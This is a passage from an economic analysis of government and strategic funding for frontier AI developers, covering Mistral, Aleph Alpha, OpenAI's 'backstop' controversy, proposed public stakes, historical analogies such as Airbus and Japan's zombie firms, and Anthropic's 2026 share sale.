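If a ministry pays more for a system than the system is worth to it, the difference is a subsidy, but that worth is hard to judge. An army may reasonably pay more for a model that runs on French computers and that no foreign government can switch off. Comparing the price only with that of an American model could therefore overstate the subsidy.

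Purchases by private companies may matter more to Mistral than purchases by governments. Mistral says more than 125 enterprises use its technology (Mealha, *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*). Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe, but it did not take part in the September funding round. Mistral expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, with the fastest growth in Asia and North America, where its customers are not European governments.

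### A frontier competitor or a supplier?

Mistral's €3 billion is worth about $3.4 billion. OpenAI's March 2026 round was about 36 times as large, and Anthropic's May round was about 19 times as large. €3 billion would last about five weeks at OpenAI's 2025 rate of spending.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, prefers to compare the company with Chinese developers, which train strong models for much less money. He told the Financial Times that the round would give Mistral computing capacity "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". He may be right even though DeepSeek's second round alone raised more than four times as much, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. If so, Mistral could join the developers that are some months behind the leaders.

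Some of Mistral's other decisions look more like those of a supplier. In August it said it would build computing capacity mainly for inference, or running finished models for customers. It also began selling GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Mensch defended this as giving customers a choice while keeping their data under regional control. He promised that Mistral's own next models would be very competitive, and the company insists that the September money will expand its frontier research.

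Mistral offers its customers control of their data and computers, which does not require having the best model in the world. Its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that politics had already affected access to AI systems and that Europe needed its own provider. A European government worried about losing access to American models might accept a European model that is a year behind as insurance. Government support would then keep a European supplier in business without adding a competitor at the frontier.

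The EU's largest plans support computing capacity in general. In July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres, and hopes to attract more than €30 billion of investment. Mealha reports that none will operate before 2027. The gigafactories could lower Mistral's costs, but its competitors may be able to use them too.

### Aleph Alpha's departure

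Political favour can do little for a company that needs a much larger training budget, as the case of Germany's Aleph Alpha shows. In November 2023 the Heidelberg company announced funding of more than $500 million from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, welcomed the deal. But German journalists later reported that only about €110 million of the funding was equity investment. Much of the rest was research funding and promised orders.

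In 2024 Aleph Alpha turned from training large general models to making software that helps governments and companies use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, explained that a European language model was not enough to build a business on. The company survived but left frontier development, and Mealha now describes it as focused on government and regulated industries.

The German government could have tried to prevent the exit by paying for larger training runs, but did not. Aleph Alpha's industrial backers also had no great need for it to train its own models, since they could use the new software with another company's models. ASML and Samsung could reach the same conclusion about Mistral.

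### Could Europe afford a rescue?

Mistral is small enough for a European government to rescue. Another €3 billion would be a small sum for the French state, but it is less clear whether France would want to pay it or whether EU law would allow it.

The European Commission's guidelines on failing companies allow governments to make temporary loans, usually for up to six months, while a company prepares a restructuring plan or closes in an orderly way. A company can generally receive rescue or restructuring aid only once in ten years. This makes it harder for a company to plan on repeated rescues and so develop a soft budget constraint. A government could still place larger orders, or buy new shares on the same terms as private investors.

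France could also make a rescue more likely by blocking a foreign takeover, which its law allows in sensitive industries, including AI. If Mistral were failing and ministers refused an American company's offer to buy it, they would face pressure to find a European buyer or rescue it with public money. Mistral might then need public money to survive only because the government had blocked the sale, as may have happened with some Chinese start-ups.

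### OpenAI's "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with The Wall Street Journal that the US government could "backstop" the company's data-centre investments. A backstop is a promise to cover losses if a borrower cannot. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) quotes her as proposing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". After strong criticism, she said that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that the company wanted a bailout.

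David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place". *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that officials confirmed the idea was not under consideration.

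But nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the administration in writing to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It had also asked the administration to provide grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing vital supplies. Senator Elizabeth Warren described these requests in a letter to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Altman later distinguished between guarantees for American chip factories, which OpenAI had discussed, and guarantees for its own data centres, which he said it did not want.

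The 35% tax credit would cut the cost of a $10 billion data centre to $6.5 billion. That is a large subsidy, but it would go to any company that built one, whether or not it was in trouble. A loan guarantee is closer to a rescue because the government pays only if the borrower fails.

Sacks's argument is strongest when one developer fails for its own reasons. If four good alternatives remain, the government gains little national capability by saving the fifth, so strategic investors who keep more developers in business also weaken the case for rescuing any one of them. The argument is weaker if all the developers get into trouble together. According to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sacks warned later that month that a reversal of AI investment "would risk recession".

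### Can a lab become too important to fail?

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from looking too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes. Politicians who fear its collapse have a reason to keep policy favourable, and investors who expect a rescue have less to fear from a bad investment. He says OpenAI gives this impression because AI companies drive much of the stock market, it has signed contracts with many powerful companies and governments, and the United States has a real interest in leading in AI. The country may not need OpenAI in particular, but Leicht doubts that the rest of the industry could escape the damage if it failed.

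That damage could spread through lenders. Axios (2025) quotes an expert who notes that Nvidia chips are collateral for billions of dollars in loans. If OpenAI stopped paying for computing, demand for chips might drop, and lenders who seized the chips would recover less than they expected. They might then refuse to lend to other data centre companies.

Leicht nevertheless thinks a bailout is unlikely. American governments have rescued companies to save jobs, as with the carmakers in 2008 and 2009, or for their strategic value, as with Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, a state that rarely decides elections. A crash would also weaken the strategic argument, because it would make people doubt that AI was so valuable. Other companies could take over OpenAI's staff and data centres more easily than they could convert a car factory. And AI is unpopular enough that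 a politician who supported a rescue might regret it.

The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama during the 2008 financial crisis, is firmer. He told Bloomberg that if AI companies go bankrupt, "they're not banks". *OpenAI’s Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble* (Harikrishnan, 2025) includes his reasoning that mortgage-backed securities ran through the whole financial system in 2008 and their holders thought they were safe. Furman expects the end of an AI boom to look more like the dot-com crash, which brought a shallow recession. He advises OpenAI part-time on labour issues, but his view does not obviously serve a company that might want government guarantees.

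Albergotti (2025) adds in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that a technology company consists mostly of talented people. If a lab closes, its researchers can keep working at the frontier for someone else. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Albergotti also quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks a government backstop is a natural conclusion for people who see beating China in AI as a matter of survival.

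Borrowing makes banks particularly fragile. Investment banks' assets in 2008 were 30 to 40 times their own capital, according to figures from the economist Gary Smith summarised in Mind Matters. At 40 times, a 2.5% fall in asset values wipes out a bank. Most large technology companies had little or no such leverage in November 2025, so OpenAI's failure would have hurt but not ruined them.

This comparison has since become less reassuring, because the large technology companies now borrow heavily to build data centres. Oracle, which depends on OpenAI, has little room to borrow more. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that the growth in borrowing had made him more worried about a bubble. Senator Adam Schiff's *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) lists banks, insurers and pension funds among those financing the expansion, often through complicated structures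 that hide who would bear the losses.

Furman's distinction still holds for the labs, since nobody keeps their savings at OpenAI. A government that feared a financial crisis would have reason to help the lenders, but it could do that and still let OpenAI close. Asad Ramzanali, speaking to Tech Policy Press, agreed that a government cheque to a technology company would be politically toxic, but thought other kinds of support more plausible. Loan guarantees for data centres, for instance, might save Oracle without paying for another OpenAI training run.

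Politicians in both parties have ruled out a bailout. Quartz reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the White House agreed on this, and Schiff wants Congress to say so clearly. But such promises are easy to make before a crisis. In 2008 Congress approved a bank bailout that many of its members disliked, because the alternative looked worse. Lenders who remember this may give these promises less weight.

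### Shares for the government

In 2026 the debate moved from guarantees to ownership. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, cites a June report by the news site NOTUS that senior officials had discussed AI companies voluntarily giving the government shares, the returns from which could go to American households. Altman had first proposed the idea to President Trump in early 2025, and Trump spoke favourably of making the public a partner in the companies. On 2 July BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake.

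A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. By comparison, the government had announced 30 investments in private companies worth $26.7 billion in total, according to Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The government would pay nothing for the OpenAI shares, so the gift would not directly help the company cover its costs.

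OpenAI's other shareholders would keep 95% of what they had, so the company's value would have to rise by about 5.3%, or $45 billion, for them to break even. They might expect government contracts, lighter regulation or cheaper capital to add that much. They might also hope to avoid something worse than losing 5%.

Sebastian Mallaby thinks the point is to signal to investors that the American government is on Altman's side and will help OpenAI win business. He argues that the company needs this because it had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in March. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, thinks OpenAI has plenty of access to capital. Mallaby's model is Intel, the struggling chipmaker in which the government took a 10% stake in 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then called the heads of other technology companies to ask them to consider Intel as a supplier.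 Intel's shares have since risen far more than those of other chip companies.

Furman objects to government stakes because they signal to investors that the government would rescue a company in trouble. A free 5% stake would give the government only a weak financial reason to rescue OpenAI, since it would lose none of its own money if the shares became worthless. The political reason might be stronger if the dividends went to every household, because a president who let OpenAI fail would be ending a payment to voters.

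Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take much more. His bill would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which reported on the text in June. Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), summarising an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reports that a seven-member commission would run the fund and the government would get votes and board seats. The researchers warn that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. They note that the administration had published no details of its own talks by July.

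The bill would probably make capital more expensive for AI developers, at least at first. Existing shareholders would lose half their holdings, and new investors would worry that Congress might do it again. If public ownership led investors to expect a rescue, that would lower the cost of capital only if it outweighed this fear. Sacks, who has left his White House post, opposes the bill because he thinks government ownership of AI would lead to surveillance and political control of information.

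### Keeping the lab but not its investors

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the government step in only after investors have given up. They argue that the labs may never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and Chinese developers give away models that are nearly as good. But hundreds of millions of people find the products useful, so they think the public should keep them.

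They would split each failed company in two. Public national laboratories, overseen by Congress, would develop the models, and regulated utilities would run the data centres, much as some cities run their own water or electricity supply. Investors and executives would get no payout, and the best-paid researchers would have to accept something like civil service pay.

Under this plan, the developer would survive but its shareholders would recover nothing, so their expected rescue value in the continuation rule would be zero. They would have no more reason to fund a doubtful training run than if the lab were going to close. Lenders might do better if the government took on the lab's debts, a question the essay doesn't address.

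The plan's weak point is keeping staff. Schneier and Sanders accept that researchers who dislike the pay can leave if private labs still offer more. If only OpenAI failed, Google and Anthropic would offer more, and the government might be left with an organisation that could no longer train frontier models. The plan would work better after a general collapse, when researchers would have fewer alternatives.

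The proposal is a plan for a crash that has not happened. Investors have not rejected the labs so far, and three months after the essay appeared, Anthropic's IPO drew far more orders than it could fill.

### How to tell whether investors count on a rescue

Lenders who expect a government to rescue a lab may charge it less interest, even if the rescue never happens. Suppose a lender can earn 4% a year on government bonds. It thinks a lab has a 10% chance of defaulting within the year, in which case it would recover 40% of its loan. It must charge about 11.1% to earn as much on average as from the bonds. If it believes the government would repay the full loan, without interest, in half of all defaults, it can charge 7.8%. On a $10 billion loan, the lab would save about $330 million a year in interest.

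Schiff suspects that AI's investors are assuming a rescue, and Leicht thinks that looking too big to fail surely helps OpenAI raise money. Neither supports this with price data. A high share price alone would not show that investors expect a rescue, because investors who simply expected large profits would pay it too.

Borrowing costs are a better guide than share values to whether investors expect a rescue, because past rescues often protected lenders much more than shareholders. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, for example, the old shareholders lost almost everything. If a lab could borrow more cheaply than other companies with similar debts, income and prospects, the reason might be that lenders expect a rescue. Economists have looked for the same advantage among large banks by comparing them with smaller ones. The comparison is harder for frontier labs because there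 are few of them and none has a close match.

The events of November 2025 offer a way around this problem. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, but Oracle had bonds whose value depended partly on OpenAI's ability to pay. If lenders had been counting on a rescue, Oracle's borrowing costs should have risen when Sacks ruled one out, compared with those of similar companies that did little business with OpenAI. Friar's remark the day before is less useful because it may have made a rescue seem more likely, but it may also have made investors think OpenAI needed one.

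The reports of a 5% government stake in July 2026 allow a similar test. But contracts would also help OpenAI's lenders, as Mallaby's account implies, so a researcher would have to compare bonds with shares. Expected contracts should raise the value of both, whereas an expected rescue should help the bonds much more than the shares.

Lenders' documents could settle the question more directly. Credit rating agencies often assess a bank twice, once on its own strength and once with any government help they expect. A higher rating for a lab or its main supplier because an agency expected such help would be strong evidence. S&P's downgrade of Oracle in July is weak evidence that the agency doesn't expect it. S&P cited Oracle's dependence on a few customers, which would worry it less if it expected the government to keep OpenAI paying its bills.

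## What happened when earlier industries were financed this way?

No frontier developer has yet gone through a long run of losses and rescues, so the best evidence on the effects of strategic capital comes from older industries. European governments paid for Airbus, which became a lasting competitor to Boeing. In the 1990s, Japanese banks kept insolvent companies in business longer by continuing to lend to them. China's support for electric cars drew in hundreds of companies, most of which soon closed.

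### Why a government might pay for an aircraft maker

An airliner is expensive to develop, and each aircraft costs less to build than the one before because the maker learns from experience. The world may therefore have room for only one or two profitable makers of a given type. In the early 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer argued that a government could make its country richer by helping a domestic company become one of them. Economists call this strategic trade policy, where "strategic" refers to how companies react to each other, not to national security (Spencer and Brander, 2008, *Strategic trade policy*).

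*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) illustrates the argument with invented profits for Boeing and Airbus. The example assumes that both would sell a new aircraft only outside the United States and Europe, so it leaves out any benefit to American and European airlines.

| Who builds the aircraft | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit without a subsidy | Airbus's profit with a subsidy of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
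| Both | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Only Boeing | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Airbus | 0 | 100 | 110 |

Suppose Boeing has a head start and can commit first. Without a subsidy, Boeing builds the aircraft and Airbus stays out because it would lose 5. If European governments promise Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it builds, Airbus makes a profit whatever Boeing does. Boeing would now lose money by building, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, and Europe is 100 better off after paying for the subsidy.

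The promise of a subsidy works only if Boeing believes it and has not yet committed itself. If Boeing had already paid to develop its aircraft, it might carry on, because stopping would not recover the money. Europe would then pay 10 to give Airbus a profit of 5, and so lose 5 overall.

A subsidy can also pay off when both companies stay in the market. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) analyses a domestic and a foreign company that each choose how much to sell in a third country. A subsidy on each unit encourages the domestic company to sell more. The price falls, the foreign company cuts back, and the domestic company's profit can rise by more than the subsidy costs.

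But the foreign government has the same incentive. In Spencer and Brander's example, each country earns 25 if neither subsidises. A country that subsidises alone earns 35 and leaves the other with 5. If both subsidise, each earns only 10, and buyers benefit from lower prices.

### What Airbus did to prices and competitors

In 1970, Boeing had 60% of the world market for commercial aircraft and Douglas 26%, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. European governments founded Airbus that year. It delivered its first aircraft, the wide-bodied A300, in 1974, but did not sell many until 1979. Airbus had to repay its government loans only if it made a profit, so they worked much like shares. Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, notes that the governments also guaranteed Airbus against exchange-rate losses.

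Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, simulated a world without Airbus, since nobody can observe one. They treated the A300 and its closest competitor, the Boeing 767, as interchangeable. In the model, each cost $1.5 billion to develop, and every doubling of a maker's total production cut its production cost per aircraft by about 13%. They set the remaining values to match the 1984 market, in which 48 aircraft sold at about $50 million each and Airbus had roughly 40% of sales.

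In the model, the European governments are shareholders who accept less than the market return, so they represent strategic capital. The table gives the results of the main simulation, with profits as present values at a 5% interest rate.

| | With Airbus | Without Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an aircraft in 1984 | $50m | $69m |
| Aircraft sold by 1998 | 573 Boeing, 398 Airbus | 542 Boeing |
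| Boeing's profit on the 767 | $1.0bn | $6.3bn |
| Airbus's profit on the A300 | −$1.5bn | None |

In this simulation, the A300 lost money even for an investor who required no return, so ordinary investors would not have paid for it and the project depended on government money. Boeing still built the 767, whereas the subsidy in Krugman's example drives Boeing out of the market. But Boeing earned 84% less from the 767 than it would have without a competitor.

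Aircraft buyers gained most. European buyers saved about $1.4 billion, almost exactly what the subsidy cost European taxpayers. American buyers saved $2.3 billion, but Boeing lost $5.3 billion. Buyers elsewhere saved $1.8 billion and paid nothing towards the subsidy. Together, these gains and losses left the world about $1.2 billion worse off, partly because two companies had paid to develop similar aircraft.

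The United States loses in every version, but the result for Europe depends heavily on how strongly airlines respond to prices, which Baldwin and Krugman could only estimate roughly. If airlines respond weakly, the subsidy costs $0.3 billion and saves European buyers almost $2 billion, but if they respond strongly, it costs about $2 billion and saves them about $1 billion.

Airbus probably kept the number of wide-body makers at two. At the start of the 1970s, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed were the three large American makers of civil aircraft. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed introduced wide-bodies so similar that both companies lost a lot of money. Lockheed stopped making civil aircraft, despite its government rescue in 1971, and McDonnell Douglas almost stopped making wide-bodies. Baldwin and Krugman conclude that Boeing would have had close to a monopoly without Airbus.

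The economist Catherine Mann questioned this in a comment published with the paper, pointing out that McDonnell Douglas might have built a competitor to the 767 if Airbus had not. In that case the European money would have determined which company competed with Boeing without changing the number of makers. Another commentator, Richard Harris, objected that Baldwin and Krugman had inferred the size of the subsidy from their own model instead of measuring it. They also assumed that Boeing received no subsidy, although many people outside the United States thought its military work helped pay for its civil aircraft.

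Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, used actual aircraft prices and sales from 1969 to 1998. They found that both companies' prices rose by about 3.7% after the United States and Europe agreed to limit subsidies in 1992, which was consistent with a 5% rise in production costs. The price increase is much smaller than the price difference in the simulation, but the agreement only limited subsidies and left both makers in business.

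Airbus eventually overtook Boeing. American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours industrial policy, presents this as a success for European governments. But it also blames Boeing for cutting research, outsourcing too much and returning cash to shareholders too quickly. Government money did not cause those mistakes, but it kept Airbus going long enough to benefit from them.

### Japan's zombie companies

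Japanese share prices fell by about 60% in the three years after 1989, and commercial land lost half its value over the ten years after 1992. Many companies could no longer repay their loans. A bank that called in a bad loan had to record the loss, which could push its capital below the legal minimum. If it classified a loan as at risk, it usually had to set aside 70% of the loan's value, compared with at most 15% if it eased the terms instead. A weak bank therefore had good reason to keep a failing borrower in business.

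Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, call the borrowers that survived in this way zombies. They could have identified zombies by low profits, but then industries full of zombies would have looked unprofitable by definition. They looked for unusually cheap credit instead, using a minimum interest bill for each company:

minimum interest = short-term bank loans × the short-term prime rate + long-term bank loans × the five-year average of the long-term prime rate + bonds × the lowest rate on convertible bonds in the past five years

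The prime rate is what banks charge their safest customers, so a struggling company should pay more. If the prime rate is 2% and the average long-term rate is 3%, a company with ¥10 billion of short-term loans and ¥20 billion of long-term loans should pay at least ¥800 million a year in interest. If it pays only ¥500 million, it counts as a zombie. The test misses a company whose bank lends it new money at normal rates to repay old loans, and it can occasionally misclassify a healthy company that borrows at very low rates.

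Caballero and colleagues applied the test to around 2,000 listed companies a year from 1981 to 2002. Until 1993, 5% to 15% of them were zombies. The share was above 25% every year after 1994, although zombies held only about 15% of all assets because many were small. In construction, the zombies' share of assets rose from an average of 4.5% before 1994 to 20% after 1995. In manufacturing it rose only from 3% to just under 10%, possibly because manufacturers faced foreign competition. Foreign companies took over several of Japan's troubled carmakers.

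Zombies can keep customers and workers who would otherwise go to healthy competitors. This holds prices down and wages up, which hurts those competitors and gives new companies less to gain by entering. The study measured jobs, not new companies, so its evidence on entry is indirect. Job creation, including at new workplaces, fell most in the industries where zombies had increased most. Productivity also tended to grow more slowly in those industries.

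The clearest effect was on healthy companies' investment. Between 1993 and 2002, the typical healthy company in wholesale trade invested less than Caballero and colleagues would have expected if zombies had stayed at their earlier level. The shortfall was worth 43% of its capital, or more than three and a half years of its usual investment. Some of this may have come from bad conditions across the industry. A more cautious estimate, which includes only the extra harm to healthy companies, is 17% of capital, still more than a year's investment.

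A slump in an industry could produce more zombies and less investment without one causing the other. Caballero and colleagues therefore compared healthy companies with zombies in the same industry and year. Where zombies were common, healthy companies still invested less relative to the zombies and had to be further ahead of them in productivity. The effect on employment was less certain and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for each company's sales growth.

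Peek and Chakraborty's *Lending to Unhealthy Firms* distinguishes companies in financial trouble from companies that operate inefficiently. Some zombies that received cheap credit may have been good businesses with too much debt, and loans that helped them reorganise or invest were not necessarily wasted. A bank deciding whether to lend again had the same difficulty as the funder in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, who cannot tell a slow but good project from a poor one.

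### Chinese electric cars

Wang reports that 500 electric vehicle ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019, attracted by subsidies, tax breaks and easy access to local production licences. In 2020 subsidies began to fall and competition increased, and roughly 400 of the companies closed. Both figures are approximate, and any count depends on whether it includes companies that never built a car.

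Lower subsidies were only one cause of the closures. Tesla had begun making cars in Shanghai at the end of 2019, so Chinese companies lost support just as a strong competitor arrived. Some of the 400 would probably have closed even if the subsidies had continued.

The survivors had cut their costs during years of price competition, which helped them sell abroad. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla worldwide. But BYD had been making cars since 2003, so it was not one of the 500 new ventures. It may have benefited from the suppliers and customers the boom created, but its success does not show that a government has to attract hundreds of new companies to get one that succeeds.

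China's governments could also end support more easily than Japan's banks could, because a government that stops a subsidy on car sales has no loan to write off. A Japanese bank that stopped supporting a borrower had to admit a loss that might threaten the bank itself. But Chinese local governments that had bought shares in a carmaker were closer to the bank's position.

### How far the cases apply to AI

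A successful airliner sells for about twenty years, so Airbus could wait five years for large orders and still have a product that airlines wanted. A frontier model loses much of its value within months, so a government that paid for one might secure a place at the frontier for a year and then have to help pay for a more expensive successor. Support can create a lasting AI competitor only if the developer's revenue grows fast enough to cover the cost of new models.

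An AI developer keeps its staff, software and customers from one model to the next. Mann made a similar point about aircraft makers, which learn across generations of aircraft as well as within each one. Anthropic's early investors paid for an organisation that now earns more than it spends on computing, even though its first models are obsolete. Judging their investment by the profits on those models alone would have made it look much worse than it was.

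Rapid copying reduces what a government can gain by driving out a foreign competitor. In Krugman's example, Europe gains 100 if Boeing leaves and loses 5 if Boeing stays, so subsidizing Airbus is worthwhile on average if the chance of Boeing leaving is above about 5%. If other companies could copy the aircraft quickly, so that Airbus would earn only 5 even without Boeing, that chance would have to be above 50%.

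A subsidy to one competitor also gives other frontier developers little reason to leave the market. Several have rich parent companies or strategic investors of their own, and they have already spent heavily on staff and data centres. They are more likely to stay and earn much less. When Airbus entered with the A300, Boeing stayed in that market but probably earned much less than it would have alone. Customers would get cheaper AI, but most of them might live outside the country that paid for the subsidy. In Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, about three-quarters of buyers' savings went to buyers outside Europe.

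Long-lived zombie firms seem less likely at the AI frontier than in Japanese construction. A bank could keep a builder going by charging it less interest, but a frontier developer needs billions of dollars of new money for each model. Without that money, a developer may survive for years, as Aleph Alpha did, but it no longer competes at the frontier.

While a weak developer is still training frontier models, however, it could harm healthy competitors much as Japan's zombie firms did. It bids for the same chips and researchers, which raises its competitors' costs, and it may sell below cost to keep customers. The test for cheap credit would miss most such developers because they have raised so much of their money by selling shares. A better test would compare what a developer pays for computing with what an unrelated customer pays for the same capacity.

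The Japanese case also suggests that a developer's main supplier may keep it going to avoid admitting a loss, as well as to avoid losing sales. If a cloud company let the developer fail, the data centres it had built for that customer would be worth less, and it would have to admit the loss, like a bank with a large bad loan.

When 400 electric car companies closed, most of the losses fell on their investors, staff, suppliers and local taxpayers. A weak AI developer can also harm people who never bought its product, for example by releasing a dangerous model or letting criminals steal one, and this could happen long before the company closes. A government that attracts many developers and waits for the best to survive therefore has to consider the risks they all take in the meantime.

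Aircraft makers can also kill people through poor work, but regulators had to certify the A300 and the 767 before either could carry passengers, so both makers had to meet safety standards however patient their investors were. Airbus's history is therefore a poor guide to how an extra competitor affects an industry where a struggling company can release its product without outside approval.

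## How many frontier developers would leave without strategic money?

Baldwin and Krugman assessed how European money had affected the aircraft market by simulating it without Airbus. AI costs and prices change too quickly for such a simulation to be very useful, but a cruder estimate is possible. If every AI investor had started requiring an ordinary return in December 2026, how many frontier developers would exit by the end of 2028 as a result?

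Only the subsidy would disappear in this scenario. Technology giants and governments could still fund AI labs if they expected a normal return, including any profits a lab brings to its parent's other divisions. The scenario also assumes that ordinary investors would stay as keen on AI as they were in late 2026, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

### Who is at the frontier?

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count as one. One reasonable rule is to include any developer that has released a general-purpose model in the past year that was no more than six months behind the best publicly available model.

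*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured such lags for models that anyone can download. For each model, Raschka found when a public proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index of general capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November and matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. A lag grows by a day each day until the developer's next release, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December. Measuring at release avoids penalising a developer for being between models.

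Epoch AI's capability index also covers models that customers cannot download. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was less than two months old. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November.

Among other Chinese developers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro lags by 2.2 months and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 by 3.4 months, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models. The page also places MiniMax among the developers releasing models close behind the frontier. The evidence for Meta, xAI and Alibaba is weaker. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, puts xAI at or near the front, and Meta and Alibaba about six months behind.

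| Developer | Lag at release | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | None | GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Probably under 2 months | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Moonshot | 64 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | 2.2 months | V4 Pro |
| Zhipu | 3.4 months | GLM-5.2 |
| Amazon | 175 days | Ergo |
| MiniMax, xAI, Meta, Alibaba | Probably within 6 months | No exact figure |

That makes eleven developers. With a two-month limit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would clearly qualify. A four-month limit would add Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and probably MiniMax. Amazon meets the six-month limit by about a week. The count excludes StepFun and Mistral, which both have state investors, because there isn't good evidence that their models come within six months.

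The choice of test matters as much as the limit. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, so some of the Chinese developers could be further behind than they appear in the table. All these figures exclude models that the leading labs have built but not released.

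### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is the best available test of whether ordinary investors will pay for a frontier developer. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but demand was strong enough to sell 980 million at $83. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) put the final total at $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest.

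Alongside the public sale, seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. They included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, all of which sell computing or chips. Part of Google's purchase fulfilled an earlier commitment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). The seven supplied about 22% of the money Anthropic raised.

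Private investors bought most of the shares at the same time and price, which is the kind of evidence European officials look for. The technology companies do not seem to have overpaid. Trading opened at $111.50, 34% above the sale price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that price, the seven companies' shares were worth $8.9 billion more than they had cost. Some professional investors thought even $83 was too much, but Anthropic had more buyers than it needed. It could almost certainly have sold the seven companies' $26 billion of shares to the public instead.

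Anthropic's accounts also suggest that it could manage without a subsidy. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, but that included $2 billion in non-cash charges related to matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

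Anthropic's spending commitments are the larger danger. They had grown to about $895 billion by the time of its amended filing in November, or roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales added almost $118 billion before fees. This money should last past 2028 if revenue keeps growing quickly, but probably not if revenue stalls and suppliers refuse to renegotiate.

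Anthropic also relies on technology giants for sales and computing, as well as investment. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through marketplaces run by cloud companies, and a few suppliers provided most of its computing. A cloud company that stopped investing would probably keep selling to Anthropic, since both sides profit, but one that wanted to favour its own models could do Anthropic a lot of harm while keeping its shares in the company.

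The same test might have given a different answer a year or two earlier. Anthropic's revenue was only $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and its operating loss for that year was more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Private investors were already covering much of this loss, but they were investing in a company that Amazon and Google had helped to build.

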